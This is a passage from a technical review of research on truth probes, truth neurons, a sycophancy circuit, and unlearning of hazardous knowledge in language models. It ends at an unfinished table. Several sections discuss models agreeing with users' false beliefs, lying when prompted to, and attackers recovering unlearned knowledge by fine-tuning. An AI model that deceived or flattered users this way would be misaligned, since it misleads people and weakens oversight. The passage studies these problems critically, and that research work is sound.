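In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether truth probes still work after pruning. They removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Wanda, using web text as calibration data. They then gave the model short statements and recorded its activations at the last token in layer 12, counting from 0. The statements covered six topics: cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors and general science. Each topic had an affirmative and a negated version. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" (false) became "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" (true). The researchers trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorizing facts about one subject.

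They picked layer 12 because true and false statements were most clearly separated there. For each number in the activations, they divided the variance between the two classes by the variance within them, then averaged over all the numbers in the layer:

separability = average of (between-class variance / within-class variance)

If one number averages 1 on true statements and −1 on false ones, the between-class variance is 1. With a within-class variance of 4, the ratio is 0.25.

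Separability fell as sparsity rose, moderately up to 50 percent sparsity and severely at 65 percent. At every sparsity level, it was highest somewhere between about layer 10 and layer 15. A probe can still work when the ratio is low, because it can combine many numbers. Suppose 100 numbers each have a ratio of 0.25, as in the example, and vary independently within each class. Their sum averages 100 on true statements and −100 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 20, so a probe that adds them up would almost never be wrong. Probe accuracy is therefore the more informative measure.

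Fu and colleagues used four kinds of probe. Logistic regression learns a weighted sum of the activations. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. Contrast-consistent search works without labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent answers for a statement and its opposite. TTPD, a method from 2024, models truth separately from whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 sets of statements, where guessing would score 50 percent. The models in the last three columns also have 50 percent sparsity overall, but it is spread unevenly over the layers.

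| Probe | Intact | Wanda | Layers with clear signal spared | Layers with outliers spared (OWL) | Combination (TPLO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 82.2% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 57.3% | 60.2% |
| Mass-mean | 90.2% | 74.9% | 74.2% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| TTPD | 93.2% | 85.6% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 87.9% |

Pruning lowered TTPD by 7.6 points and contrast-consistent search by 27, so much of the damage depends on the probe. On negated statements about cities, logistic regression fell from 99.4 to 72.2 percent, while the mass-mean probe fell only from 99.7 to 95.2 percent. Both probes read the same activations, so the information was still there, but the direction logistic regression had learned from the other topics no longer worked for cities. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues more generally that a truth probe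 can fail even when a linear classifier could still recover the truth.

The best probe, TTPD, also lost less of its accuracy to pruning than the model did. When half of Llama's weights were removed, its accuracy fell from 82.5 to 60.5 percent on BoolQ and from 66.5 to 51.9 percent on RTE, two of the tasks from the 2024 refusal experiments. The model kept 32 percent of its margin over guessing on BoolQ and 12 percent on RTE, while TTPD kept 82 percent. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty, but it gives no reason to think that pruning damages the truth signal more than it damages performance on other tasks.

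Quantization seems to disturb these signals less than pruning does. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) compared the same Llama model at 16 and 4 bits. Probe accuracy was almost identical, and close to 100 percent in the upper layers. It remained that high when the prompt told the model to lie, although such prompts often made it answer falsely at either precision. This test recorded activations just before the model answered "True" or "False", while the pruning test used bare statements, so the two results are not directly comparable.

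The results under deceptive prompts show why probe accuracy and honesty need separate measurements. They are also weaker evidence about what the model represents as true than they seem. If a model consistently gives the opposite of the true answer, a probe trained on its activations could do well by detecting the answer the model is about to give and reversing it.

### Why protecting the clearest layers backfired

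Wanda normally removes the same share of weights from every layer. Fu and colleagues expected detection to improve if they removed fewer weights from the layers with the highest separability. They set each layer's sparsity in proportion to 1 minus its share of the total separability, within limits, and kept the overall sparsity at 50 percent. Detection got slightly worse with all four probes. The drop is within the variation between runs for three of them but is clear for TTPD, which also lost about 2 points on both Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B.

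Their explanation involves outliers, weights whose Wanda score is more than five times the layer's average. An existing method, OWL, removes fewer weights from layers with many outliers. It prunes the first ten layers of Llama 3.1 fairly evenly, whereas the separability rule had pruned them heavily so that the middle layers could keep more weights. Fu and colleagues therefore combined the two in a method called TPLO. It takes the sparsity of the first ten layers from OWL and of the later layers from the separability rule, then shifts all the values so that the average sparsity is again 50 percent.

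There is also a simpler reason to expect the first attempt to fail. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and separability describes that total, so a clear signal at layer 12 may come mostly from layers 3 to 8. Weights after layer 12 can't affect a probe at layer 12. Deleting all 19 later layers would leave the probe just as accurate, though the model could no longer write a sentence. Sparing layers 13 to 15 because their signal is clear therefore uses up part of the budget without helping that probe.

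This suggests a control that the paper lacks. Pruning layers 0 to 12 to 40 percent and the other 19 to about 57 percent would also give 50 percent overall. If the result matched TPLO's, neither outliers nor separability would be needed to explain the improvement.

TPLO's headline accuracy of 88 percent was measured with the TTPD probe, and most of the gain comes from OWL. With web text as calibration data, TPLO scored 87.9 percent and OWL alone scored 87.8. On Llama 2 13B, TPLO scored 87.2 percent, below both OWL (88.4) and plain Wanda (87.6). TPLO's advantage was larger with the weaker probes, but results also varied more between runs.

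Changing the calibration data helped little. Fu and colleagues took questions and correct answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, used GPT-4o to expand them into longer passages, and replaced half of the web text with the result. With TPLO, this raised TTPD to 88.7 percent but lowered the other three probes. Fu and colleagues suggest that the weights Wanda preserves matter mainly for syntax. That makes sense, since Wanda's score depends on how large the inputs are and the added text contains no contrast between true and false statements. The change also raised the pruned model's scores on TruthfulQA by about a point on most measures, but the calibration text contained that benchmark's answers.

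### Truth neurons

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for the parts of a model that produce truthful answers and tested them by ablation. They worked with single units, meaning individual activation values inside the MLP blocks and attention layers, and scored them with integrated gradients, a relative of SNIP:

attribution = (activation − baseline) · average slope along the path between them

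Integrated gradients averages the slope over 20 steps between the baseline and the actual activation, while SNIP uses only the slope at the current value. This makes integrated gradients less prone to error when the effect of a change levels off.

The models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, labeled A and B in random order. Li and colleagues used only questions that the model got right. For each unit, they subtracted its attribution to the incorrect answer from its attribution to the correct one. They kept units that scored near the top on at least 40 percent of the questions. They chose the units using one half of the data and used the other half to test whether the difference was statistically significant. Then they set the chosen units to zero.

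| Model | Units zeroed | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6% | 63.5 → 62.9% | 62.1 → 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9% | 58.6 → 55.2% | 51.9 → 44.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4% | 60.1 → 59.5% | 50.8 → 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3% | 70.2 → 62.4% | 61.3 → 53.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0% | 63.4 → 52.1% | 45.2 → 44.7% |
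| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4% | 59.1 → 49.9% | 58.7 → 55.7% |

Zeroing the same number of random units left TruthfulQA accuracy almost unchanged in every model, so the chosen units matter to the task. But as with random weights, this control is easy to pass, because it did not match the random units to the chosen ones by layer or activation size.

Li and colleagues interpret the losses on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) as evidence that the units encode truthfulness in general. But a model that has lost knowledge, or the ability to match an answer to its letter, would also do worse on all three benchmarks. Without a control task unrelated to truth, any loss of accuracy counts as evidence for truth neurons. OLMo 2 7B, for example, lost 1.4 points on TruthfulQA, where it was near chance to begin with, and almost 23 on MMLU, which left it close to the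 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Those 655 units evidently matter more for exam questions than for avoiding misconceptions.

With 37 units zeroed, Llama 3.1 8B picked the correct answer 43 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. These units may help the model reject popular misconceptions, which TruthfulQA uses as wrong answers. Testing the model on free-form questions, with false answers that aren't common misconceptions, would show whether it had become generally untruthful or only more prone to popular misconceptions.

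The number of units also depends on a cutoff that Li and colleagues tuned by hand for each model. They found that a strict cutoff left too few units for suppression to have much effect, while a loose one damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. The difference between 35 units in one model and 655 in another is therefore weak evidence of how compactly each model stores truthfulness.

### A circuit for sycophancy and lying

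Honesty is easier to test when a model gives the right answer to a neutral question and a different one under pressure. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief, in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. The prompts had the form "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?", where X was either right or wrong. A separate set asked whether a statement was true or false.

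Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they write in the two conditions:

head score = ‖W_O · (v⁺ − v⁻)‖

Here v⁺ and v⁻ are the head's average value outputs on the two kinds of prompt, and W_O is the matrix that carries them to the rest of the model. Like Wanda, the score combines weights with activations and does not use the loss, but it first subtracts one average from the other. A head with the same average output on both kinds of prompt therefore scores zero, however active it is.

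In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads for sycophancy were also among the top 15 for judging statements, and the median overlap across the twelve models was 67 percent. Zeroing the 13 shared heads raised Gemma's rate of sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. Random heads with output weights of similar size had much less effect on Gemma's preference between agreeing and disagreeing.

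A probe could use the outputs of these heads to tell true statements from false ones, but Gemma doesn't need that signal, since it classifies statements just as well without the heads.

Results were less consistent in other models. Qwen3 8B agreed with every false belief in the test, and zeroing its shared heads lowered the rate by 61 percentage points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. Its true-or-false accuracy was 50 percent both before and after, so that test can't show that the model kept its knowledge. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the outputs of all 57 shared heads with their averages changed sycophancy no more than doing the same to random heads. Restoring the heads' activations from prompts with a correct belief closed 13 percent of the gap between the two conditions, compared with less than 1 percent for random heads. Pandey calls the heads sufficient but not necessary in the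 largest models, although "sufficient" overstates a 13 percent effect.

The main comparison also uses "lying" loosely, to mean a signal that separates true from false statements, even though the model isn't telling any lies. Pandey also tested instructed lying, where the prompt tells the model to assert something false. The overlap with the top sycophancy heads was then smaller than in the main comparison for most of the seven models tested, ranging from 25 percent in Phi-4 to 74 percent in Qwen3 8B.

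### Sparse autoencoders on pruned models

A probe is trained to detect one chosen distinction, while a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. A developer who monitors a model this way would want to know whether the dictionary still works after pruning.

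Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, tested three models with 1 or 2 billion weights. They applied a ready-made dictionary for the intact Gemma 3 1B to a copy that Wanda had pruned to 50 percent sparsity. The dictionary left only 2.4 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 1.1 percent in the intact model. On this basis, they recommend reusing dictionaries. But the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to about 34,000, so it could barely predict text. Since the dictionary could reconstruct the activations of a model this damaged, good reconstruction does not show that the features still function as they did before pruning.

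They also trained new dictionaries on the intact and pruned models and counted the features that appeared in both. In Gemma 3 at 30 percent sparsity, 67 percent of features survived Wanda and 52 percent survived magnitude pruning, yet the Wanda-pruned model had a worse perplexity (822) than the magnitude-pruned model (333). Removing a well-preserved feature changed the model's output about as much as removing a poorly preserved one, so survival did not predict importance.

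The most surprising result is that rare features survived best. With magnitude pruning at 30 percent, 76 percent of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15 percent of the most frequent fifth. This would be reassuring if it held for features related to safety, which are probably rare in ordinary text. However, the result may come from the way the dictionaries were trained. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4 percent of their features, so the features a dictionary learns depend heavily on its starting values. The comparisons across pruning levels seem to have used the same starting values. Training adjusts a feature only when it is active, so a rare feature may match across two dictionaries because training barely moved it from the same starting point in both. Repeating the comparison with different starting values would test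 this explanation.

### Has anyone located honesty with pruning scores?

No study appears to have used pruning scores to find the weights behind honest behavior and then tested those weights by deleting them. Fu and colleagues used Wanda to compress a model and measured the side effects on probes. Li and colleagues looked for the source of truthful answers, but they used integrated gradients on activations and measured accuracy rather than honesty. Pandey's sycophancy test is closer to honesty, but it ranks whole attention heads.

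Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues probably made the closest use of weight scores, with edits that made five models more resistant to orders to lie. But a model could resist by refusing the order, as it would refuse other bad instructions, without becoming more or less honest when nobody mentions lying.

A direct search for weights that support honesty could adapt the signed score that Orgad and colleagues used for harmful answers. The target data would be honest answers given under pressure to say something false, limited to questions the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. The preservation set would contain the same questions without the pressure, and ordinary instructions, so that the method spares factual knowledge and the general ability to follow instructions. If deleting the selected weights made the model give in to pressure while still answering the neutral questions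 correctly, that would be good evidence that those weights support honesty. The test would need several kinds of pressure, since weights found using only flattering users might affect only sycophancy.

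## Hazardous knowledge: choosing weights for unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that an attacker who gets around its refusals still can't retrieve it. Researchers have used importance scores to choose which weights to delete and which weights an unlearning algorithm may change. Knowledge may be harder to remove cleanly than a behavior, since Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities by pruning.

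### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, made an early attempt to remove a skill from language models by pruning. They chose programming, a powerful skill with good datasets and little risk in research. The method compares forget data, which contain examples of the skill to remove, with retain data, which contain examples of what the model should keep. It deletes single units inside the MLP blocks or attention heads, together with the weights that produce and read them. Each unit's score is

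score = importance on forget data / (importance on retain data + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Importance is usually the unit's average absolute activation. Most units stay near zero on most inputs, so Pochinkov and Schoots assume that a unit matters when it moves away from zero.

For example, suppose unit A's average activation is 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text, while unit B's is 2.0 on code and 2.5 on general text. Ignoring ε, A scores 3 and B scores 0.8, so the method deletes A first. B is more active on code, but deleting it would probably harm performance on general text more. As in the earlier four-weight example, the ratio can also be high for units that matter little to either kind of data.

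Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2 percent of the MLP units at a time and recalculated the scores after each step. Recalculating can identify backup components, and it worked slightly better than making the whole cut at once.

Accuracy here means how often the model's top prediction for the next token was right. When OPT-6.7B had lost about 35 percent of its coding accuracy, it had lost 5 percent of its general accuracy. When it had lost about 80 percent of its coding accuracy, it had lost 20 percent of its general accuracy. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than programming was from general text. Hazardous biology may be similarly hard to separate from ordinary biology, because the two share so much.

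Separability also varied between model families. In a version of OPT with 1.3 billion weights, the gap between the loss on code and the loss on general text was 59.6 points when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP units and 28.4 when they pruned attention units. In Pythia, a model of similar size, both gaps were about 46 points. The OPT developers used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and the Pythia developers did not. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes units more specialized, but the two families differ in other ways too.

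They expected pruning to remove a skill rather than hide it. They did not retrain the pruned models to test this, because they thought it would take too much compute.

### The WMDP benchmark

Programming is a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures dangerous knowledge directly, with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 25 percent.

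Because WMDP is public, its questions must not give attackers instructions. The academics and technical consultants who wrote them first worked out how a model might help an attacker at each stage of an attack, from gathering information about a computer network to exploiting a weakness in it, or from planning a biological attack to building and testing an agent. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous information, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The test is intended for unlearning methods, which should lower a model's accuracy on WMDP while preserving its accuracy on general tests such as MMLU.

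According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The first inference is less safe for a model that has gone through unlearning than for an ordinary model, because the unlearned model may still contain the answers but no longer select them. Li and colleagues checked for this after applying their own unlearning method, which fine-tunes a model to change its activations on hazardous text and keep them stable on harmless text. Linear probes and adversarial attacks did not recover the knowledge. They did not expect unlearning to withstand later fine-tuning by an attacker, and proposed that companies apply it after any customer fine-tuning and before serving the model.

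### WAGLE: choosing which weights to update

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the whole model. Gradient difference, for instance, raises the loss on the forget data while lowering it on the retain data. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget data as examples of bad answers. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps these methods but updates only the weights with the highest attribution scores.

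The score estimates how the forget loss would respond to a small change in one weight if the model then readjusted to keep the retain loss as low as possible. Jia and colleagues assume that the retain loss has the same curvature γ along every weight and that weights do not interact. For a weight w, with slope f on the forget loss and slope r on the retain loss, this gives

score = w·f − (1/γ)·r·f = f·(w − r/γ)

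The term w·f is the SNIP score before taking the absolute value, and the other term accounts for the readjustment. The method ranks weights by the absolute value of the result.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP and MMLU for Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model with 7 billion weights.

| Unlearning method | Weights updated | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.9% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
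| Gradient difference | all | 33.9% | 34.8% | 44.6% |
| Gradient difference | chosen by Wanda | 55.1% | 38.7% | 50.9% |
| Gradient difference | chosen by WAGLE | 32.2% | 30.4% | 55.3% |
| NPO | all | 33.2% | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| NPO | chosen by Wanda | 56.4% | 41.2% | 55.2% |
| NPO | chosen by WAGLE | 30.2% | 29.2% | 50.3% |

WAGLE lowered WMDP scores slightly more than updating all weights did, but its larger benefit was preserving general knowledge. With gradient difference, it reduced the drop in MMLU score from about 14 points to 3. Masks based on Wanda, which ignores the forget data, preserved MMLU scores only because they left much of the hazardous knowledge in place.

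These results do not show that WAGLE finds where the model stores hazardous knowledge. It typically worked best when it selected 80 to 95 percent of the weights, so it mainly chooses a small share to leave unchanged. Jia and colleagues also tuned the percentage selected for each task, but used the same balance between forgetting and retaining for every method. Giving more importance to the retain data might have prevented some of the drop in MMLU score without any mask.

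Another reason for doubt is the value of γ, which Jia and colleagues set to 0.000001 for WMDP. With this value, a weight of 0.02 with a retain slope of only 0.00001 has r/γ = 10, which is 500 times the weight. For any weight with a retain slope of this size, the score therefore depends mostly on the product of the two slopes. It is high for weights that affect both losses and low for weights that affect only the forget loss, which is nearly the reverse of the set difference. Choosing the high-scoring weights could still be useful, because training on the retain data can use them to repair damage, but it would not isolate hazardous knowledge.

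The WMDP comparison doesn't include a random set of weights of the same size as a control, but Jia and colleagues did include one on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about fictional authors. Both measures in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Weights updated | Forgetting, gradient difference | Utility, gradient difference | Forgetting, NPO | Utility, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
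| All | 0.516 | 0.812 | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| Random | 0.495 | 0.809 | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.535 | 0.813 | 0.960 | 0.619 |

Updating randomly chosen weights produced nearly as much forgetting as updating the ones WAGLE chose. Under NPO, the random choice reduced utility much more, which is the best evidence that WAGLE's choice matters. Oddly, though, utility was also 0.14 lower with random weights than with all weights updated. If the random mask also froze only a small share of the model, a drop that large suggests that NPO is sensitive to small changes in the setup, and WAGLE's gain of 0.06 over updating everything may be less reliable than it looks.

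### Saliency masks and random masks in image classifiers

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, ran this control more thoroughly on SalUn, a method developed for image models. SalUn ranks weights by the size of the forget loss's slope with respect to each weight, and updates only the top share. Unlike SNIP, it does not multiply the slope by the weight. In the version they tested, the network trains on images of the unwanted class with random wrong labels and on images of the other classes with correct labels.

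The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn's mask, which covered half the weights, with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. They kept the training objective, learning rate and amount of computation fixed. They removed ten classes per dataset, one at a time, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

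Unlearning with SalUn's mask, a random mask or no mask stopped the network from assigning images to the forgotten class. To see whether the class was still recognizable inside the network, the researchers averaged the activations for five of its images and checked whether other images of the class lay closer to that average than to the averages for other classes. On CIFAR-10, this was true of 93.2 percent of the images with SalUn's mask, 93.9 percent with a random mask and 93.6 percent with no mask, but only 41.5 percent in a network trained from scratch without the class. The same test was inconclusive on CIFAR-100, where the results varied widely between classes. Linear probes showed almost no difference between the masks on either dataset.

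Habbati and colleagues attribute this to where the gradient is concentrated. On CIFAR-10, about 92 percent of its energy (the sum of the squared slopes) lay in the last two groups of layers and the output layer, so any mask would mostly affect the same part of the network. But the final group and the output layer alone have about 83 percent of the energy and 75 percent of the weights, so the gradient is only slightly more concentrated than the weights are.

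Another experiment counts against the explanation. The researchers froze the final group and the output layer, and trained only the earlier quarter of the weights. The network still stopped predicting the forgotten class, but a linear probe could recognize it. On CIFAR-100, however, recovery from five examples was 59 percent, compared with 25.5 percent under SalUn. The choice of layers therefore affected how the network arranged the images internally, but no choice erased the class.

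The paper also describes the masks for different classes as heavily overlapping, but its numbers do not support this. On average, two masks shared about 57 percent of their weights (a Jaccard index of 0.40), while two random halves of the weights would share 50 percent (an index of 0.33). An overlap this low could mean that the masks are specific to each class or that they are mostly noise. Comparing masks from two separate samples of the same class would help distinguish these explanations.

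It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Habbati and colleagues limit their conclusion to the setting they studied, and hazardous knowledge is much harder to delimit than an image class. Their result also does not contradict WAGLE's. They tested whether the mask affects how much of the forgotten class can be recovered, while WAGLE's clearest advantage was in preserving other abilities. A mask could preserve those abilities without making the removed knowledge harder to recover. To test this in a language model, one could run WAGLE and random masks of the same size on WMDP, then try to recover the removed knowledge.

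### Suppressed answers and erased knowledge

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. Suppose part of a network computes

y = c·(w·x)

where the weights in w store many facts and a single weight c passes the result on. Setting c to zero makes every answer disappear, but w is unchanged. If someone then fine-tunes the model on a few of those facts, the slope for w starts at zero and the slope for c does not. Training therefore begins by restoring c, which also brings back facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

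A relearning test fine-tunes a model on the kind of material it was supposed to forget and measures how quickly its performance recovers. Fast recovery alone does not prove that the knowledge remained, because a model with related knowledge may learn the material quickly the first time. Researchers should therefore compare the model's recovery with how quickly a model that never saw the material learns it. They can also fine-tune on similar material that does not contain the removed facts. If the model then states those facts more often than it could by guessing, they were still in its weights.

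### LACUNA: knowledge planted in known weights

Unlearning results are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows where a model stores a fact. Checking one localization method against another shows only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the model would store the facts before training it on them.

As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the researchers used an existing collection of profiles of fictitious people, with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Training on a profile could change only the weights assigned to that profile's group, while training on ordinary text could change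 all weights. When each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights, the models did not reliably memorize the details.

Three groups then served as forget data and three as retain data. Boglioni and colleagues measured precision with an AUC, which here is the chance that a method's changes single out a random planted weight over a random other weight (0.5 is guessing). They tested three existing methods:

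- AlphaEdit edits selected early and middle layers while trying to leave other facts unchanged.
- MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the network where the forget and retain data differ.
- SimNPO, a relative of NPO, updates the whole model.

They also built an oracle, which applies plain gradient difference but may change only the weights known to store the forget data. The table gives the results for removing email addresses. The "reproduced" columns show the share of tokens the model still predicted correctly in the answers it was meant to forget.

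| Method | Precision, 1B | Reproduced, 1B | MMLU change, 1B | Precision, 7B | Reproduced, 7B | MMLU change, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.1 | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −1.8 | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.2 | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

None of the existing methods did noticeably better than chance at finding the planted weights, and the same held for the other three kinds of detail. A method can still suppress information well without locating its weights precisely. In the larger model, MemFlex suppressed the addresses as well as the oracle did and lowered the MMLU score no more, but the model's probability for the correct answers about retained profiles fell almost to zero, compared with 99.9 percent under the oracle.

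The test puts methods that select whole layers or modules at a disadvantage, because the planted weights are scattered evenly through the network and no choice of layer can raise the score above 0.5. But when Boglioni and colleagues checked precision within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex edited, it was no better. None of the three methods ranks individual weights, so LACUNA does not show whether SNIP or WAGLE would do better.

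Pruning scores might struggle for a different reason. A weight can matter a great deal to an answer without having changed when the model learned that answer. If training stores an address by moving a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, removing the address means moving the weight back to 0.50. SNIP instead estimates the effect of moving it to zero, which would also remove whatever the weight did before.

To test whether the removed details could return, the researchers fine-tuned the last two layers on details of other people, then prompted the model 200 times for each of the 100 forgotten profiles. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after the oracle. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. The advantage did not hold for every kind of detail. SimNPO and the oracle resisted recovery equally well for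 phone and license numbers, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex.

The oracle also differs from the other methods in its training objective and settings, not only in its precision. Its success is therefore consistent with the value of precise targeting but does not establish it. The comparison lacks the control used in the SalUn experiment, which here would mean running the oracle's objective with a random mask of the same size, and again with no mask.

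### Selective Gradient Masking: assigning the weights in advance

A developer who trains a model from scratch can decide where hazardous knowledge will go, so they don't have to search for it later. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the paper's largest model, with 254 million weights, the reserved part of each layer was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units.

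During training, text labeled as part of the unwanted subject can update only the reserved weights. For some of the text labeled as ordinary, the developer switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text, including any with an uncertain label, trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

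Developers could instead filter unwanted text out of the training data, but filters miss some of it. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missed text by training small models on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they removed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Gradient measurements suggest that so little remained because, once the reserved part had begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text mostly updated that part too. In the range they tested, from 8 to 64 million weights, larger models leaked less Spanish into the rest of the model.

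The researchers trained the 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared their method with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For the same performance on other subjects, their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also slowed learning, which was equivalent to wasting about 5 percent of the computation.

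They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all the data. The comparison included RMU, the WMDP team's unlearning method, which changes a model after training.

| How biology was removed | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
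| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The paper's headline result is that relearning took seven times as long after Selective Gradient Masking as after RMU. A more informative result is that the model relearned biology about as slowly as the strictly filtered model, which had seen very little of it. The quick recovery after RMU suggests that RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge. Slow relearning could also reflect a weaker model overall, since the Selective Gradient Masking model had somewhat worse general performance than the filtered models. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, its relearning curve eventually met that of the weakly filtered model.

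These models were too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so the evidence is about how well they predicted biology text, not whether they could help an attacker. Biology also made up 3.7 percent of the training tokens, probably much more than dangerous material would.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to a 1-billion-weight model and about 6 million Wikipedia articles, each of which they could remove separately. Every article used 500 shared MLP units per layer and its own random selection of 100 units from a pool of 8,000. Facts found in only one article tended to collect in that article's units, because the shared units received competing updates from all other articles. Switching off an article's units removed most of its unique facts but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much as retraining without the article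 did. In another experiment, they removed the Harry Potter books. Fine-tuning reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps, but this removal withstood it.

Shared facts can survive the removal of a single source, which is a drawback when those facts are hazardous. Dangerous information may appear in many documents or follow from harmless ones, so a developer would have to treat all such documents as one source, which again requires finding and labeling them before training. Even complete removal would not stop an attacker from putting the missing information into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with data filtering.

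## Do different datasets point to the same safety weights?

Wei and colleagues identified their refusal weights in 2024 using a single collection of harmful requests, AdvBench. If those weights are a fixed part of the model, another collection should identify the same ones. Li and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* and found only low to moderate agreement between datasets. They conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods can't find it. Their figures are also consistent with a large set of weights shared across datasets, and with several different sets of weights that do the same job.

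### Three criteria and four kinds of method

Li and colleagues propose three criteria for a real safety region:

- Reliability: changing the region changes how safely the model responds.
- Locality: changing the region leaves other abilities alone.
- Convergent identifiability: different safety datasets lead to the same region, even when they cover different types of harm.

Reliability and locality roughly match necessity and specificity, and earlier papers had tested both to some extent. Li and colleagues found no earlier test of the third criterion. It is demanding because a model might recognize requests about drugs and requests about copyright with partly different weights, then refuse both with the same weights. In that case, even a perfect method would find different regions for the two topics.

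The comparison covered four kinds of method. SNIP and Wanda select individual weights. SafeNeuron scores whole rows or columns of the weight matrices by how much the model's internal representation changes without them, and keeps those that rank near the top for every harmful request in the dataset. SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive middle layers, and NLSR selects weights inside LoRA updates.

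For SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron, the first of the ten datasets came from each method's original paper. The other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a public collection that labels questions and answers by type and severity of harm. Li and colleagues used only the most severe examples. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, and 200 for SafeNeuron.

The table gives the ten-way overlap, which is the number of items in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. The figure after each arrow is the overlap once Li and colleagues removed the items that scored high on ordinary instructions. The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover different cutoffs. For the Llama models, the cutoffs before this removal ran from the top 1 percent of weights to the top 9 percent.

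| Model | SNIP | Wanda | SafeNeuron |
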